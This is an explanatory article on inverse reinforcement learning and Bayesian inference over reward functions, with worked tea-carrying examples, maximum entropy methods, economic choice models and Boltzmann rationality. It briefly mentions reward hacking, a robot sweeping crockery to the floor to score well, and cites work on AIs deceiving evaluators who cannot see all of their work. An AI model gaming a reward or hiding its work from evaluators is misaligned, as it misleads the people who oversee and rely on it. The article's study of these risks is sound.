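# Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Inference over Reward Functions: Learning What People Want from Their Choices

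## The problem of inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from how they behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect a lot of reward. In IRL, the machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Engineers care about this problem mainly because the machine can then act on what it has inferred, but the inference is also useful to people who only want to explain or predict behaviour.

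Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has origins in several fields. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing IRL in 1998, but add that control theorists had been studying essentially the same problem since the 1960s under the name "inverse optimal control". Economists separately developed "dynamic discrete choice", which estimates people's preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that its mathematics has converged with that of IRL. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Russell, 2000) describes an early machine-learning version, in which the task was to extract a reward function from optimal behaviour. But people rarely behave optimally, and a finite record of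 their behaviour fits many reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), therefore combined prior knowledge with the evidence of a person's actions to assign a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing one.

### Why not write the reward down?

A designer can sometimes write down the reward function directly. In chess, as Rawat and Rust point out, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and that is all a learning program needs. Household jobs are harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ask how one would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows which function of a camera image corresponds to "clean". A designer might settle for counting the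 objects still visible on the table, but a robot could then earn full reward by sweeping the crockery onto the floor. Christiano and colleagues warn that simple approximations often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying what people want.

Specifying a reward by hand gets harder as the designer corrects its omissions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car merging into dense motorway traffic. A first attempt might give +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car beside it, and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This reward doesn't account for leaving a safe gap behind the car in front or not cutting in just ahead of the next one, so the designer adds terms for those and then has to balance all the terms by trial and error. Arora and Doshi grant that a roughly specified reward is good enough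 in many domains, so the case for inferring rewards rests on the domains where it is not.

Inference is attractive when people cannot write the reward, because they can still supply evidence about it. They can do the task themselves, and a recording of this is called a *demonstration*. When the task is too awkward to show, such as moving a robot with many joints and a very unhuman body, they can often still recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues relied on this when they asked people which of two short video clips was better, a judgement known as a *comparison*. People also give evidence without meaning to. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, mention someone pushing a robot away, someone switching it off in a panic, and shoes that someone has lined up at the entrance to a home.

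### A small task in numbers

The formal theory describes tasks as *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). Suppose someone is carrying a full cup of tea from a doorway to a table. The direct route crosses the wrinkled edge of a rug, where one crossing in ten ends in a spill. Walking around the rug takes one more step and carries no risk of a spill.

The *states* of this MDP are the doorway, the rug, a first and a second stretch of boards, the table, and a spill. The *actions* at the doorway are to cross the rug or to go round, and after that the only action is to walk on. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. From the rug, the chance is 0.9 for the table and 0.1 for a spill. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there. The *starting distribution* always puts the person in the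 doorway. The *reward function*, R, gives 10 to the table, −20 to a spill and 0 to everything else. (Some authors attach rewards to actions or transitions instead of states, but the choice makes little difference here.) The *discount factor*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.8, a reward one step away is worth 0.8 of the same reward now.

A *trajectory* is one run of the task, written as a sequence of states. Its *return*, G, is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

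G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The path doorway, rug, table has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.64 × 10 = 6.4. The path doorway, rug, spill has a return of 0.64 × (−20) = −12.8. Going round reaches the table one step later, for a return of 0.512 × 10 = 5.12.

A *policy*, π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for instance "always go round" or "toss a coin at the doorway". The *value function*, V, gives the return a person can expect on average from a given state when following a given policy. The *Q-function* does the same for a state and a first action: Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. When the policy afterwards is the best one available, the usual symbol is Q*. For the tea carrier,

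Q*(doorway, rug) = 0.9 × 6.4 + 0.1 × (−12.8) = 4.48

Q*(doorway, round) = 5.12

so going round is the better choice, and the coin-tosser's value at the doorway is the average of the two numbers, 4.80. In longer tasks nobody adds up whole trajectories like this. The Q-value of an action equals the reward now plus γ times the value of wherever the action leads, and one can work through a task with that relation, the Bellman equation, one step at a time. The rug is worth 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = 5.6 to someone standing on it, and 0.8 × 5.6 gives 4.48 again.

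Now suppose a spill is no worse for this person than losing the tea, so its reward is 0 instead of −20, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Candidate reward function | Value of crossing the rug | Value of going round |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (spill = −20) | 4.48 | 5.12 |
| Careless (spill = 0) | 5.76 | 5.12 |

The careless person should cross the rug. An onlooker can therefore learn something about which kind of person is holding the cup by watching which way they go.

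### Bayes' rule for reward functions

How much the onlooker learns is a matter for Bayes' rule. Write D for the data, meaning the choices observed so far. Then

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability of a reward function before any evidence. P(D | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the observed choices. P(R | D) is the *posterior*, the probability of the reward function given those choices. The denominator P(D) is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, so people usually write that the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

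To use Bayes' rule, the onlooker needs a rule for how reward functions lead to choices. A crude one is that people take the route that is better for them nine times in ten. If the person goes round, the likelihood of that choice is 0.9 for a careful person and 0.1 for a careless one. If careful and careless start out equally probable, multiplying by the prior gives 0.45 and 0.05, and rescaling these to add up to one gives a posterior of 0.9 for careful. If the person goes round a second time, the posterior rises to about 0.99. The prior matters most when evidence is scarce. An onlooker who began with only a 20 percent belief in "careful" would be at about 69 percent after the first trip, rather than 90.

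Whether the tea spilled adds no evidence about the reward beyond the person's choice. Once the person has stepped onto the rug, the chance of a spill is one in ten whatever they want, so that factor appears in the likelihood of every candidate reward function and cancels. Bajgar and colleagues drop the transition probabilities from their likelihood for the same reason.

With only two candidate reward functions, we can calculate the posterior by hand. But a realistic set of reward functions is infinite, and the posterior then has no exact formula except in a few special cases.

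### Four things to specify

The calculation was possible only because the example assumed answers to four questions without stating them. Every method that learns rewards from people needs answers to the same questions.

1. Which reward functions are candidates. The tea example had two. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small grid world containing a rug, where a reward function is a set of three weights: for avoiding the rug, for not getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. Other methods use a neural network with a great many parameters. No amount of data will lead to a reward function outside the set, so if the tea carrier goes round because she wants to keep the rug clean, an onlooker who considers only the cost of spills will misread her.
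2. What the data are: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, a press of the off switch.
3. The *choice model*, meaning the probability of each human choice under each candidate reward function. It supplies the likelihood. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its value. A choice model also needs a list of the options the person was choosing from. Someone comparing two clips has the list in front of them, but someone giving a demonstration is choosing among everything they might have done, and Jeon and colleagues caution that a machine can get that unseen list wrong.
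4. What the person could see when choosing.

Authors usually don't state what they assume the person knows. In an MDP, a policy takes the state as its input, so modeling a person as following such a policy assumes that the person knows the state. Arora and Doshi observe that some methods use richer frameworks for the person giving the demonstration, but they call the MDP "the most popular model by far". Their formal definition of IRL assumes that the machine observes every demonstrated trajectory perfectly, but it doesn't specify what the demonstrator saw.

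The omission can lead to confident errors. In the doorway example, a sofa might hide the rucked-up edge from anyone standing there. A person who thinks the rug is safe expects 6.4 from crossing it and 5.12 from going round, whether they are careful or careless, because they do not think a spill can happen. Both kinds of person now cross nine times in ten, so seeing somebody cross carries no information about how they feel about spills, and the posterior should stay at fifty-fifty. An onlooker who assumes the edge was visible will repeat the earlier calculation and become 90 percent sure that the person is careless. Seeing more people with the same blocked view cross would make that onlooker surer.

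What a person can see is mathematically part of the choice model, but it is easy to overlook because a model written in terms of true returns looks complete without it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train chatbots, developers fit a model of the reward to people's comparisons and then train a policy to score well on it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, found that earlier theoretical work on RLHF assumed that the *evaluator*, the person doing the comparing, sees everything that happened. This full-observation assumption fails whenever part of the machine's work happens out of the evaluator's sight.

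### Inferring a reward and copying behaviour

If a person can demonstrate a task, a machine can be trained to copy them without inferring a reward function. The simplest form of copying is *behaviour cloning*, which uses the demonstrations to train a policy to predict the person's action from the state. It needs neither a prior nor a model of why people choose as they do. Behaviour cloning may well be the better option when the machine will face much the same situations as the person did.

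(The vocabulary is untidy. Textbooks often use "imitation learning" for every way of learning from demonstrations, IRL included, and "apprenticeship learning" for the kind that goes through a reward function. Elsewhere "imitation" means copying only, and that is the sense that contrasts with IRL.)

The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how small errors carry a cloned policy into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it has little training data and makes larger errors. The book gives the example of a robot that must drive across a city quickly after seeing an expert drive some routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain junction but can fail at one the expert never passed. A robot that has inferred a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

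In the tea example, a machine that has copied a careful person has learned "at the doorway, go round". If somebody flattens the rug so that it no longer trips anyone, the machine will still go round. A machine that has inferred the careful reward function, and is given the information that the rug is now safe, calculates that crossing is worth 6.4 and going round 5.12, so it crosses. The person would want this, even though they never demonstrated it. Ng and Russell, in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward function as good as before. A reward function learned from a person can also be used by a robot whose arm may need different movements to clean the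 same table.

Economists value inferred preferences for similar reasons. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and seldom changed the rate much, so past behaviour offers little to copy or extrapolate from when predicting the effects of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used the choices Danish car owners made under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the same people would choose under other rates.

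To use a reward function in a new situation, the machine must also know how that situation works and plan within it. The inferred reward function must also be right about what matters in the new situation, which the old choices may not have tested. For the tea carrier, going round the rucked-up rug is better whenever the spill penalty is worse than −10, so a person with a penalty of −20 and a person with a penalty of −50 should both go round. If the rug were improved so that only one crossing in twenty-five ended in a spill, the first person should start crossing it, while the second should still go round. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the conditions of its training, whereas a reward function can "in principle" transfer to new ones. Demonstrations from a single environment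 determine the reward function only partly, so how far it transfers depends on whether that part is what matters in the new environment.

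## Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Russell (1998) posed the problem in the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave it an exact treatment. The paper assumes optimal behaviour, and two of its three algorithms also assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy, not just a few recorded trajectories. Even with the entire policy, a huge number of reward functions fit. Much of the later work on demonstrations develops ways to choose among them or to avoid having to choose.

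### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

Suppose there are n states, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the transition probabilities. To keep the notation short, call the person's action in each state a₁, even if it is "turn left" in one state and "wait" in another. The condition then needs five symbols:

- R is a column of n numbers, the reward of each state.
- Pₐ₁ is an n-by-n table. Row i gives the chance of each next state when the person takes a₁ in state i.
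- Pₐ is the same table for some other action a.
- γ is the discount factor.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In this notation the Bellman equation for the person's policy is V = R + γPₐ₁V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R

The entry in row i and column j of the inverse matrix is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by someone who starts in state i. Multiplying the matrix by R adds up the rewards of those visits.

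Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the rest of the proof for students in a few lines. A policy is optimal exactly when the person cannot gain, in any state, by taking some other action once and then going back to the policy. The person collects R(s) whichever action they take, so it cancels from the comparison. Only the values of the next states are left, and Pₐ₁V must be at least as large as PₐV in every row. Putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

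(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the condition holds whatever the person did. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. The condition also holds for any reward that is equal in all states, because both actions then lead to equally good states.

In the tea-carrying task, the person has a choice only at the doorway, so the condition is a single inequality. If every state other than the table and the spill has zero reward, the condition for a person who goes round is R(spill) ≤ −R(table). The careful person's rewards of 10 for the table and −20 for the spill satisfy it, as do rewards of 0 for both. Rewards of −5 for both also satisfy it, because someone who dreads reaching the table as much as spilling the tea would go round to delay the unpleasant outcome by one step.

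### Margins and sparsity

Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring reward functions that make the person's choices clearly right instead of merely tied for best. For each state, they compute how much value the person would lose by taking the next-best action once and then resuming the policy. They add up these losses over all states and choose the R with the largest total, or *margin*. A version in lecture slides from Brown University (2024) counts the loss against every other action. Doubling R doubles every loss, so Ng and Russell limit the size of the rewards. They also subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient explains. The result is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

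The tea example shows how arbitrary the answer can be. When the person goes round, the loss from crossing instead is

0.8 R(first boards) + 0.64 R(second boards) − 0.8 R(rug) − 0.064 R(table) − 0.064 R(spill)

With a limit of 10 on each reward and no penalty, the margin is largest when both stretches of boards are worth 10 and the rug, the table and the spill are each worth −10. These rewards wrongly describe the careful tea carrier as someone who likes floorboards and dislikes tables. With λ = 0.1, the rewards for the table and the spill drop to zero, but the boards still have a high reward. With λ above 0.8, the solution is R = 0 again. A machine that planned with either of the non-zero solutions would keep going around the rug after somebody flattened it, and inferring a reward was supposed to prevent that mistake.

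One choice is very little evidence, and a larger task would impose more inequalities. But the margin and the penalty are preferences about the form of the answer and contain no information about what people want. Margin methods also work poorly when demonstrators are imperfect. Rawat and Rust relay an objection by Brian Ziebart, who developed the main alternative, that a margin method requires the demonstration to clearly beat everything else under one reward function. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and they depend on things the model leaves out.

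### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked only for a policy that does as well as the expert's and no longer required finding the right reward function. They describe each state by k *features*, numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate, for instance, whether a car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the unknown list of weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

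The value of a policy is then also a weighted sum:

expected return of π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. It is the expected discounted count of each feature. For the tea carrier, take "at the table" and "tea spilled" as the two features. Going round has counts of 0.512 and 0, and crossing the rug has counts of 0.576 and 0.064. Multiplying by the careful person's weights of 10 and −20 gives 5.12 and 4.48, the same values as before. (Dividing both weights by 30 would bring them within Abbeel and Ng's limit without changing which route is better.)

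Now suppose a machine finds a policy π̃ whose counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's counts, μ(E). The difference in value between the two is

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ(E)‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second step holds because a weight vector has length at most 1 if the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1.

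The proof doesn't depend on a particular w, so the bound holds for every allowed set of weights, including the true one. The machine can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing what the expert wants, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward function. For example, a robot that always goes round has the same counts as the careful person, so it earns the same reward as she does whether she values a spill at −20 or −50. But the guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrations took place, because a policy's counts change when the transition probabilities do.

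To find such a policy, the algorithm keeps a list of candidates, starting with an arbitrary one. It looks for the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats. At the end, a designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the machine can choose one at random before each run, with probabilities set so that the average feature counts come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features, and does not grow with the number of states.

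Abbeel and Ng (2004) tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of cells. It needed far fewer demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance than a program that copied the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere. They also built a motorway simulator in which the learner's car was faster than all the others. One of them demonstrated five driving styles, some deliberately bad, for two minutes each.

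| Driving style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
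| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The weights make sense, although the theory did not guarantee this. For example, the weight on collisions was near zero for the driver who ignored other cars. But the driving results are more a demonstration than a test, because Abbeel and Ng chose each policy by inspection and had no true reward to score it against.

This argument depends heavily on the reward being linear in the features. Suppose the only feature is speed and the expert always drives at 50. A machine that drives at 30 on half its trips and at 70 on the other half has the same average speed. Every reward that is linear in speed rates the two equally, but hardly any passenger would. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward isn't linear, the loss grows only in proportion to the largest departure from the linear form, but that departure is large for a passenger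 who hates both 30 and 70.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies can match the same feature counts, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the counts and has the highest *entropy*, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). Entropy is largest when all trajectories τ are equally probable, so maximizing it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the counts.

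For now, suppose that actions have certain outcomes, so that choosing actions amounts to choosing a trajectory. Write f(τ) for the feature counts of one trajectory and f̄ for the average counts in the demonstrations. The task is to maximise entropy subject to Σ P(τ)f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint (θ to the counts and ν to the total) and setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

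−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + ν = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers θ play the part of reward weights, and θ·f(τ) is the return. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Poor trajectories become rare without becoming impossible, so a single bad demonstration no longer rules out the true reward function.

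It remains to find θ. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ·f̄ − log Z(θ). Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the feature counts that the model expects, so

gradient = f̄ − E[f(τ)]

or observed counts minus expected counts. If a driver takes a toll road on 20 of 100 trips and an equally good free road on the rest, the observed toll count is 0.2. A model that starts with θ = 0 expects 0.5. The gradient is −0.3, so the weight on tolls falls, and it stops falling at about −1.39, where the model also expects a toll on one trip in five. At that point the counts match and Abbeel and Ng's bound applies. The function has no false peaks on which the search could get stuck.

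A city has far too many routes to list. In practice, a backward pass from the destination computes a value for each state, and a forward pass uses those values to compute how often the model visits each road. Normalising over whole trajectories also changes the predictions. Imagine three equally good routes, one reached by turning left and two by turning right and then choosing again. A model that looks only at the best route behind each turn gives the left-hand route a half and the others a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each of them a third. (That can mislead too, if the two right-hand routes differ by only a few metres.)

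In the first large test, described in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues trained the model on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. Rawat and Rust put its accuracy at nearly 80 percent on Pittsburgh trips that were not in the training data. Routes suit the method well because a driver's choice of turn determines which road comes next.

### When outcomes are random

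Carrying tea across a rucked-up rug is different, because the person chooses to cross but does not choose whether to trip. Suppose we apply the trajectory formula here, weighting each trajectory by exp(return) times the probability of its random steps. Crossing safely gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(6.4), or about 542, going round gets exp(5.12), or about 167, and spilling gets almost nothing. The model therefore predicts that a careful person will cross 76 percent of the time, although crossing is the worse option on average. It treats the lucky outcome as something she could choose. Rawat and Rust describe this as a bias towards risk-seeking, which arises because the entropy of trajectories mixes the randomness of the person's choices with that of the world.

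Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to random transitions, and Ziebart and two colleagues introduced *maximum causal entropy* in 2010. Causal entropy adds up only the randomness of the actions, each taken given the state at the time:

H(π) = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Maximising it while matching the discounted feature counts leads to a policy in place of a distribution over trajectories:

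π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The sums in the first and last lines run over actions. The formula for π is a *softmax*, and the other two lines are a "soft" Bellman equation, which replaces the value of the best action with a smoothed maximum. The model now averages over random next states before taking the exponential, so it no longer treats chance outcomes as the person's choices. The careful person's two options have Q-values of 4.48 and 5.12, and the model predicts that she crosses 35 percent of the time. The gradient is still observed minus expected counts, and the old and new versions agree when nothing is random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this the most popular formulation of IRL.

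By using the true probabilities P(s′ | s, a) to explain choices, the method also assumes that the person's beliefs about them are accurate.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had this model more than twenty years earlier. In 1987 John Rust, studying when to replace bus engines, extended a model of one-off choices by Daniel McFadden to sequences of decisions. In Rust's model people do not randomise at all. The reward for an action is R(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a passing influence that the person feels and the economist cannot see, and the person always takes the action that is best for them at that moment. If the ε terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, then the economist should expect

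π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

with σ setting the spread of the hidden influences. At σ = 1 this is the maximum-causal-entropy policy, and Q obeys the same soft Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust show that fitting Rust's model by maximum likelihood gives the same gradient too, observed feature counts minus expected ones. The Gumbel curve is there largely for convenience. Hidden influences with an ordinary bell curve would be just as plausible, but they give no exact formula.

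The two traditions explain the same probabilities differently. In IRL, the person's policy is random, and the entropy term represents a taste for randomness. Rawat and Rust, as economists, do not see why anyone would have such a taste. In the economic model, the choices look random only because the observer doesn't know everything that influences them. Because the probabilities are identical, no record of choices can show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for a machine that acts for someone. Suppose a person crosses the rug on 35 percent of her trips. If those crossings are mistakes, a robot serves her best by always going round. If she crossed because she was in a hurry, a robot that always goes round would take the wrong route on those trips.

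Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn from recorded transitions, without specifying the transition probabilities, still depend on this assumption. They describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers took the reward as known, since a server presumably wants to win the game, and inferred what players believed about where to serve. The researchers attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. If they had instead assumed accurate beliefs and inferred the reward from the same serves, they would have had to explain the errors as something the players wanted.

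### Neural networks and Google Maps

All of these methods solve a planning problem again each time they adjust the reward, which takes a lot of computation when the world is large. One way to avoid this is to train two neural networks against each other. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the machine's, while the machine learns to produce actions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. This extends Abbeel and Ng's matching from a few features to the frequency of every state and action. However, the classifier's scores depend on the environment in which it trained. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. The ant trained with generative adversarial imitation learning failed completely. A related method, which separates the reward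 from the effects of the environment, allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works assumes that transitions are not random and that the reward depends only on the state.

The largest published application is much closer to the original taxi problem. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred travellers' route preferences over a road network of 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road. Rawat and Rust report that the reward function had 360 million parameters and that there were 110 million trips.

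Barnes and colleagues had a practical reason to learn rewards rather than copy routes. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of copied turns would need separate entries for every destination in the world. If each stretch of road has a reward instead, the same road rewards work for every destination. Google can compute them once, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route whenever someone requests one.

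To limit the computation needed for training, they split the world into regions and combined two kinds of planning. For the first H steps, their algorithm uses the softmax policy, which is slow to compute but tolerant of noisy behaviour. After that, it assumes that the driver takes the single best route, which is quick to find. The algorithm is equivalent to a margin method when H is zero and to maximum entropy when H is unlimited.

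The main result is a relative improvement of 16 to 24 percent in route quality, the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share rose from about 43 percent, using estimated travel time plus hand-designed penalties, to about 50 percent. The 24 percent gain was for two-wheelers, which had no worldwide data. A relative gain of 16 percent is large for a service of that size, although the recommended route still didn't exactly match the traveller's about half the time.

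Most of the gain came from a richer reward function. In a smaller test on a set of metropolitan areas, the new algorithm matched 45.5 percent of driving routes with a linear reward and 50.3 percent with a reward that combined a neural network and a sparse linear part. With the same combined reward, a margin method matched 46.8 percent and ordinary maximum entropy 50.1 percent, which suggests that allowing for noise in people's choices helped but that the exact way of doing so made very little difference.

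A model can match the routes travellers took without learning what they prefer. Barnes and colleagues used trips recorded while the app was giving directions, so some of the agreement may come from drivers following those directions. As with the hidden rug edge, if most drivers have never heard of a quiet shortcut, the model will assign it a low reward because they don't take it.

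## A single choice model for demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback

The softmax formula that maximum-entropy IRL and Rust's economic model share is not limited to demonstrations. With one extra parameter it can supply the likelihood for most kinds of human feedback. The parameter is the *rationality parameter* β, and researchers call the model *Boltzmann rationality*. Suppose a person chooses from a set of options, and option c leads to a return of G(c), or an expected return if chance is involved. Then

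P(c) = exp(βG(c)) / Σ exp(βG(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. With β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, they pick the best option more and more reliably, until in the limit a single choice rules out every reward function under which some other option was better.

With two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom by exp(βG(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B)))

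where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With β = 1, the person picks the better option 73 percent of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 88 percent of the time when they differ by 2. With β = 5, a difference of 1 is enough for over 99 percent. The onlooker in the tea example assumed that people take the better route nine times in ten. That is Boltzmann rationality with β at about 3.4, because the two routes differ by 0.64 for the careful and the careless person alike.

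Only the product of β and G affects the probabilities. Someone with large rewards and a small β can behave exactly like someone with small rewards and a large β, so analysts usually fix either β or the scale of the rewards. Bierlaire's *Logit with multiple alternatives* sets the equivalent parameter to 1.

### Where the formula comes from

The two-option formula follows from Rust's assumption that people choose the option with the highest sum of value and hidden influences. The person compares G(A) + ε(A) with G(B) + ε(B), where the hidden influences ε(A) and ε(B) are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with spread 1/β. Such a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)).

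Write Δ for G(A) − G(B). The person picks A whenever ε(B) is less than ε(A) + Δ. If ε(A) equals x, the chance of this is exp(−exp(−β(x + Δ))). Averaging over x, using the Gumbel density βe^(−βx) exp(−e^(−βx)), gives

P(A over B) = ∫ βe^(−βx) exp(−e^(−βx)(1 + e^(−βΔ))) dx

Substituting u = e^(−βx) leaves the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−βΔ))) for u from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), or σ(βΔ). A large β therefore means that the hidden influences are small compared with the returns. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits McFadden with proving in 1974 that, conversely, the hidden influences must have this type of distribution if choices follow the softmax formula.

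The formula is older than the derivation. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option version in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons, and machine-learning papers still call it the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce obtained the version for many options from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) brought it into economics.

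### What the noise stands for

β measures how noisy people's choices are but doesn't identify the cause of the noise. Suppose a developer asks 100 people which of two chatbot answers is better, and 73 pick answer A. With β = 1, the best-fitting gap in reward is about 1. Perhaps A is better for everybody and 27 people made a mistake. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula in a roughly similar way, by imagining a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. If we know only how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average, Boltzmann rationality is the choice rule with the highest entropy, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

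But the 27 may have had reasons the developer could not see, just as the tea carrier crossed the rug because she was in a hurry. Or, since the developer has pooled many people's answers, tastes may differ, so that 73 people always like short answers and 27 always like long ones. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he began with a distribution of tastes across the population, in which a change in cost leads some people to switch options.

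If tastes differ, the chatbot should give different people different answers. Asking the same people the same question again would help to tell differing tastes from mistakes, because careless mistakes, unlike settled tastes, vary each time. A dataset with only one judgement per person per question is not enough to separate them.

Human judgements of text contain a lot of noise. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to compare machine-written summaries of forum posts. The volunteers agreed 87 percent of the time when one summary came from a clearly worse system, but only 65 percent when both came from good ones. Boltzmann rationality predicts more disagreement when the summaries are closer in quality, although differing tastes could produce the same pattern.

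### Grounding feedback in trajectories

A comparison of two trajectories fits the formula directly, but an instruction or a button press does not have a return. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each option the person had to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. In their model, the person chooses option c with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return of ψ(c)). They call any feedback that fits this description a *reward-rational choice*. To use a new kind of feedback, one has to specify the options the person had and what each means for the machine's behaviour.

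| Feedback | What the person chose from | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have carried out | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping here, or the path the robot was going to take |
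| Instruction | Everything they could have said | A random choice among the trajectories that fit the words |
| Praise or punishment | Praising or punishing | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

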